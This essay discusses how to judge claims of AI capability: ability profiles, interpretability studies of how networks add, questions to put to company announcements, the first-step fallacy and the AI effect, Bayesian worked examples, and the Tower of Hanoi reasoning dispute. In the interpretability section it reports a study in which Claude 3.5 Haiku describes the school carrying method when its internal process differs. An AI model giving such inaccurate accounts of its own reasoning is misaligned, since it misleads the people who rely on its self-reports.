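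The more relevant test is whether the predictions hold up on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues removed whole types of task from the predictor's training, and in another test whole benchmarks, then had it predict results on what they had removed. Its predictions were less accurate than on familiar material, but still better than those of two other methods, one based on numerical summaries of the questions' wording and the other on a language model trained to predict success directly. Its advantage was largest on the unfamiliar tasks. We would expect this if the ratings describe something that different kinds of task have in common, while the other methods rely more on superficial features of particular questions.

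The ratings can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. One test built from civil-service exams was supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also required a good deal of specialist knowledge, so a low score could reflect either poor reasoning or missing knowledge. The researchers could check these rival descriptions question by question. Another test, meant to measure reasoning about time, consisted almost entirely of questions of medium difficulty, so it couldn't show how a model would do on easy or hard ones.

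A profile like this distinguishes a beginner from a specialist better than an average does. A cook who fails everything above level 3 on every scale is a beginner, while one who fails only the dishes that demand high heat is a specialist who lacks that part of cooking.

But the method can find a gap only if one of its scales measures the missing ability. ADeLe's questions were all text, so its profiles don't cover counting mugs in a picture or clicking the right button, both of which have caused many failures. A model could look strong on all 18 scales and still be unable to operate a spreadsheet. The questions also came from existing benchmarks with gradable answers, so even the "unfamiliar" tasks probably resembled the familiar ones more than much real work does.

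### Looking inside the network

All the methods so far judge a system only by its outputs. Researchers can also look inside a neural network to find out how it gets its answers. If it uses one procedure that works for every case, that is a reason to expect success on untested cases. If it uses many narrow rules, it may fail wherever no rule applies.

Arithmetic is a natural place to try this because we know exactly what a correct procedure looks like. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a tiny network on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. At first the network memorised those and failed on the others, but after much more training it got nearly all the others right too.

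They then worked out how it did this. The network represents each number a as an angle, wa, where w is a fixed rate of turning. It stores the cosines and sines of the angles and combines those of the two numbers using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A second formula gives the sine of the same total angle. For each possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. It does this for five values of w and adds the results, so the correct answer stands out clearly from its neighbours.

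To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed those five components from the network's calculations, and the network could no longer add. When they instead removed nearly everything else, it could still add. This is stronger evidence of coverage than any number of correct sums from one corner of the table, because the same procedure applies to every pair of numbers.

Large language models do arithmetic in a messier way, using what Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of several open models, including versions of Llama. Each of a small set of units responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely. No single unit can add, but together they usually pick out the right answer. Switching off the units that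 applied to a particular sum made the model much worse at it than switching off the same number of other units.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied some of the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) and came to a different conclusion. They found that the models store numbers along a spiral and add them by rotation, much as the tiny network does. The two accounts may be compatible, since many units with narrow patterns could together produce a rotation. But even for adding two small numbers, it isn't always clear whether a model uses one procedure or many rules.

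Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer. Another works out that the answer ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match what had happened inside it.

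The part of the network that handles "6 plus 9" was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model was completing a journal reference and had to work out the year from the volume number. This is direct evidence that the skill covers more than the task in which researchers first found it. Testing the model only on written sums couldn't have provided that evidence.

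Evidence about mechanisms has two main limits. First, researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow skills such as addition, as Freiesleben pointed out, so nobody can yet use this evidence to check whether a model has a general ability to prove theorems or do legal research. Second, knowing a system's mechanism isn't enough to tell how much it can do. A large enough collection of narrow rules may cover everything users ever ask for, and a model with a perfect procedure for addition may still misread the numbers on a receipt.

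### Four questions for a reported success

A reader of a company's announcement usually can't run any of these tests. But they can check whether it answers four questions.

1. *What did the system attempt?* The reader needs the number of tasks, the number of tries at each, and the help the system had. OpenAI's 372 mathematical results mean more alongside the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 means something different once the reader knows about the 62.7% with standard software.
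2. *How did someone choose the tasks?* A random sample from the work that the reader cares about is the best evidence. Success on tasks that the developer picked because the system was good at them is weak evidence about the rest of the domain, as in the example with ten sub-domains. If testers chose questions because models had failed them, as in Humanity's First Exam, the score probably makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use.
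3. *Where do the failures lie?* They may all involve one sub-domain or one demand, such as reading images, and an average hides this. OpenAI reported that its agents' success on research tasks that take people four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, but success also depends on the kind of work. If the announcement mentions no failures, the reader should ask whether anyone looked for them.
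4. *What did the developers train the system on?* Success is better evidence of wide ability if the kind of task was unfamiliar, and not just the exact questions. Where the company doesn't say, the safest assumption for a famous benchmark is that the system has practised.

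## How far should a success or a gap change one's mind?

Company announcements rarely answer all four questions, so people usually have to judge an AI system from a few successes and failures. They can make two opposite mistakes. Some people treat an early success as a first step toward general intelligence. Others decide, whenever a machine does something hard, that the task never required intelligence.

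### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in its early years, used the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step" for the belief that an early success leads on to the whole. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this a standard criticism of AI. In his version, the fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards real intelligence since the first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

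One of Dreyfus's examples was STUDENT, a 1964 program that solved algebra problems written in English. It looked for words like "times" and "equals" and treated the text between them as unknown quantities, so it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Daniel Bobrow, who wrote the program, still called it a first step towards communicating with computers in natural language. People can now talk to computers in ordinary English, but the methods that made this possible didn't come from STUDENT's rules.

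In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies about AI, the first of which is the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Her three examples of systems that people described as first steps toward general intelligence are Deep Blue, Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

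Her examples look less alike now than they did in 2021. Deep Blue's chess search led to little else. But GPT-3 belongs to the same family as the models that won olympiad gold, so it was a step towards something much more capable, whether or not that family ends in general intelligence. The first-step fallacy is a bad argument, but its conclusion can still be true. In 2020, nobody could tell from GPT-3's successes alone whether it was a step towards something more capable or a dead end. They also needed some reason to think that similar methods would overcome the next obstacles.

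### When nothing seems to be in the way

A newer argument, which TsviBT calls the "no blockers" intuition, doesn't depend on a continuum. On this view, researchers have removed the known obstacles between existing systems and AGI, so AGI could arrive at any time. TsviBT objects that a bridge doesn't hold weight merely because nothing is blocking it from doing so. Somebody has to know how to build it, and failing to see a problem doesn't provide a design.

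The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out to TsviBT that things that grow do, roughly, succeed unless something stops them. Breeders improve their animals with hardly any understanding of how the animals work inside. TsviBT accepts this but replies that breeders choose among animals that already work very well, whereas AI developers have no such stock. This reply seems too quick, because developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing, and much of the thinking behind it may be recoverable from the text. How much is recoverable is one of the main points of disagreement.

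Others argue that, with so many people trying to build AGI, someone will find whatever is missing unless the obstacle is very serious. TsviBT considers this a fair reason to expect discoveries, but a poor reason to think that people have already made them.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, TsviBT complains that people see AI performing many new tasks and conclude that current research will soon produce systems that succeed at truly novel ones. This is another enthymeme. Its missing premise might be that the tasks AI can do have been getting more novel, and that the trend will continue. Anyone who relies on that premise has to justify expecting the trend to continue.

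An audience member compared the discussion to whack-a-mole, since Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming Tsvi named but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that developers can try again if they fail to fix a shortcoming. They also don't need to fix them all, as long as AI becomes good enough to speed up research on the rest. And developers had already changed their methods twice, by adding training on human feedback for ChatGPT in 2022 and by training models to reason on problems with checkable answers in 2024.

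In the 2025 exchange about the olympiad, Nesov replied more generally that some kind of observable evidence has to be able to change a forecast. There could always be serious obstacles that nobody can see, but at some point there won't be any, and a person who always suspects them will still suspect them then.

This is a good reply to anyone whose doubts no result could reduce, but it leaves open which results should reduce them. Demski, who took the more optimistic side of the debate, did name an observable weakness. When he asked models to prove a new theorem, they usually produced a plausible argument that assumed its own conclusion, and in newer versions the error was only harder to spot. Models have since proved many new theorems, including some famous ones, so anyone whose doubts rested on that weakness should now have fewer doubts.

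### The AI effect

The opposite mistake, called the *AI effect*, is to decide that a task doesn't take real intelligence once a machine can do it. A well-known summary, Tesler's theorem, is that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that once people understand how a system works, they often call it just computation. Reading printed text and recognising speech were central problems in AI before they became ordinary software.

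The psychologists Monin and Santoro used the same name for a related finding. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. So reading about AI can change what people consider essentially human. But the participants were rating human nature, not what particular tasks require, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how people judge an AI system.

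The AI effect is sometimes justified. People who said after Deep Blue's win that chess doesn't require general intelligence were correcting a false belief about chess, even if they seemed to be changing their standards after the fact. But it is a mistake to make this correction automatically, because if every success is taken to show only that the task was easier than it looked, no success can ever count in a system's favour.

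Someone who thought that only a general intelligence could play chess well, and later thought the same about solving Winograd schemas, was wrong both times. They should also be less confident about the next task they name.

### What a success should change

After a system performs impressively, people tend to raise their opinion of it but forget to lower their estimate of how much generality the task needs. TsviBT calls lowering that estimate the "missing update".

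Suppose that before a test we think there is a 10% chance that a system is general. Independently of that, we think there is an 80% chance that the task needs generality. A general system always succeeds. A narrow system never succeeds if the task needs generality, and succeeds half the time if it doesn't. That leaves four cases:

| System | Task needs generality? | Chance beforehand | Chance of success | Chance of both |
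|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | 8% | 100% | 8% |
| General | No | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Narrow | Yes | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow | No | 18% | 50% | 9% |

The system succeeds, which had a 19% chance overall. General systems account for 10 of those 19 points, so the chance that the system is general rises from 10% to about 53%. Cases where the task needs generality account for 8 of the 19, so the chance that the task needs generality falls from 80% to about 42%.

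People can misread a success in two opposite ways, by treating it as certain either that the task needs generality or that the system is narrow. The first assumption leads them to conclude that the system is general, and the second that the task doesn't need generality. It was reasonable to be certain that Deep Blue was narrow, because everyone knew how it worked and what else it could do, but that certainty usually isn't justified for a new language model.

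### What a gap should change

Now suppose the same system has a gap, such as being unable to read a simple diagram. We think 20% of general systems and 90% of narrow ones would have this gap. After the success, the odds were 10 to 9 in favour of "general". Multiplying each side by its chance of showing the gap gives 2 to 8.1, so the chance that the system is general falls to 2/10.1, or about 20%.

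The gap also changes our view of the earlier task. If the gap is equally likely whether or not that task needed generality, the chance that it did falls again, from 42% to 16%, because the success now looks more like the work of a narrow system. Even so, the system is twice as likely to be general as it seemed at the start, so going back to the initial 10% after finding the gap would ignore the evidence from the success.

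These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Let g be the starting chance that the system is general, n the chance that the task needs generality, and s a narrow system's chance of success when it doesn't. After a success, the chance that the system is general is

g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − n)s)

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | General, after the success | General, after the success and the gap |
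|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 20% |
| Starting chance of 1% instead of 10% | 9% | 2% |
| Starting chance of 50% | 91% | 69% |
| Task has a 50% chance of needing generality, instead of 80% | 31% | 9% |
| Task has a 95% chance of needing generality | 82% | 50% |
| Narrow systems succeed 90% of the time when they can, instead of 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 80% of general systems have the gap, instead of 20% | 53% | 50% |

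Two people can therefore see the same success and the same gap and reasonably end up at 2% and 69%, mostly because they started with different estimates.

How far a success should change one's mind depends on the starting chance and on (1 − n)s, the overall chance that a narrow system would have succeeded, which is 10% in the original example. Practice on similar tasks raises this second chance, and so does selective reporting. Suppose a developer tries ten such tasks and announces one success without mentioning the other nine. If the tasks are independent, a narrow system has a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. The announcement then raises the chance that the system is general only from 10% to about 15%.

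How far a gap should change one's mind depends only on the ratio between 20% and 90%. A gap that general systems have nearly as often as narrow ones is almost no evidence that a system is narrow. The 20% is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because people are the only general systems that anyone has studied closely. A general AI might have gaps that people don't, so the figure may be above zero even if no healthy adult shows the gap.

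Gaps with a common cause shouldn't count separately. Suppose someone finds five office programs that a model can't operate. If the model fails at all five because it clicks in the wrong place, it has one gap, and the chance that it is general should drop from 53% to 20%. Counting five gaps would mean multiplying by the ratio five times, which would lower the chance to 0.06%.

### From one gap to general inability

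A single odd error is weaker evidence than any of this. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture may count them correctly on the next try, so we need to know whether an error happens again before treating it as a gap.

Even a lasting gap may be a limit of only one kind of system. Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that a translation program couldn't work out the meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen," a sentence from a short passage about a boy's toy box. Readers understand at once that this pen is an enclosure for children, since a toy box is far too big to fit inside a writing pen (Asia Times, 2020). Bar-Hillel thought a program with rules of grammar and meaning would be "powerless" here, even if it could process a whole book at a time.

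He was probably right about programs of that sort, which had no facts about the sizes of things. But it would have been wrong to conclude that no machine could ever translate such a sentence. Language models pick up many such facts from text, and they now translate well enough for everyday use. He had warned against taking a first success as evidence that the whole problem could be solved, but people could also read too much into the gap he pointed out.

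In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. When a program later won a game, people took this as refuting him, but he protested that he had only described what programs could do at the time.

### When the test is at fault

A system may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test is flawed. Suppose we think there is a 70% chance that a model has an ability and, independently, a 20% chance that the test is so flawed that everything fails it. Suppose also that on a sound test, models with the ability pass and the others fail. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 32%, and the chance that the test is flawed rises to 45%. If somebody then proves that the test was impossible, the chance that the model has the ability returns to 70%, because it would have failed whether or not it had the ability.

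Something close to this happened in 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to about zero. Newspapers covered the result widely, and some critics took it as proof that such models can't reason.

One of the puzzles was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For larger groups, the study used a boat that held three people, which makes the puzzle solvable for at most five pairs. The study also gave the models puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution.

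*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that had solutions. The number of pairs had not been the obstacle, since the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

This reversed only part of the original finding. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles but pointed out that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves. They also argued that a boat for four makes the puzzle a poorer test of planning. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs, but it was a different model, so its success doesn't explain why the others failed.

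The other disputed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The Apple study's models began to fail at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255, when the models still had plenty of room to write the answer, though critics had suspected that they ran out. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still struggled at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make each move with a tool and see the result, but this didn't delay the collapse either.

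A different set-up made a huge difference. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. It worked like this:

1. They wrote a correct general strategy into the instructions.
2. For each move, they made fresh calls to the model that included only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
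3. They threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong.
4. They kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and then made that move.

Voting helps so much because a small error rate ruins a long task. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish the 255 moves for eight disks only about 8% of the time. If p is the chance of a correct answer and the model has one likely wrong answer, the correct one gets k votes ahead first with probability

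1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero.

People who had concluded in June 2025 that systems built from language models couldn't carry out long, exact procedures were therefore shown to be wrong within months. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so their result is evidence that the model can follow a plan, but not that it can devise one. It also doesn't show that a single model can keep track of a long puzzle without help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on increasingly difficult puzzles, and most still went from reliable to unstable to failing. The models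 did better on puzzles with a strong template, such as the Tower of Hanoi.
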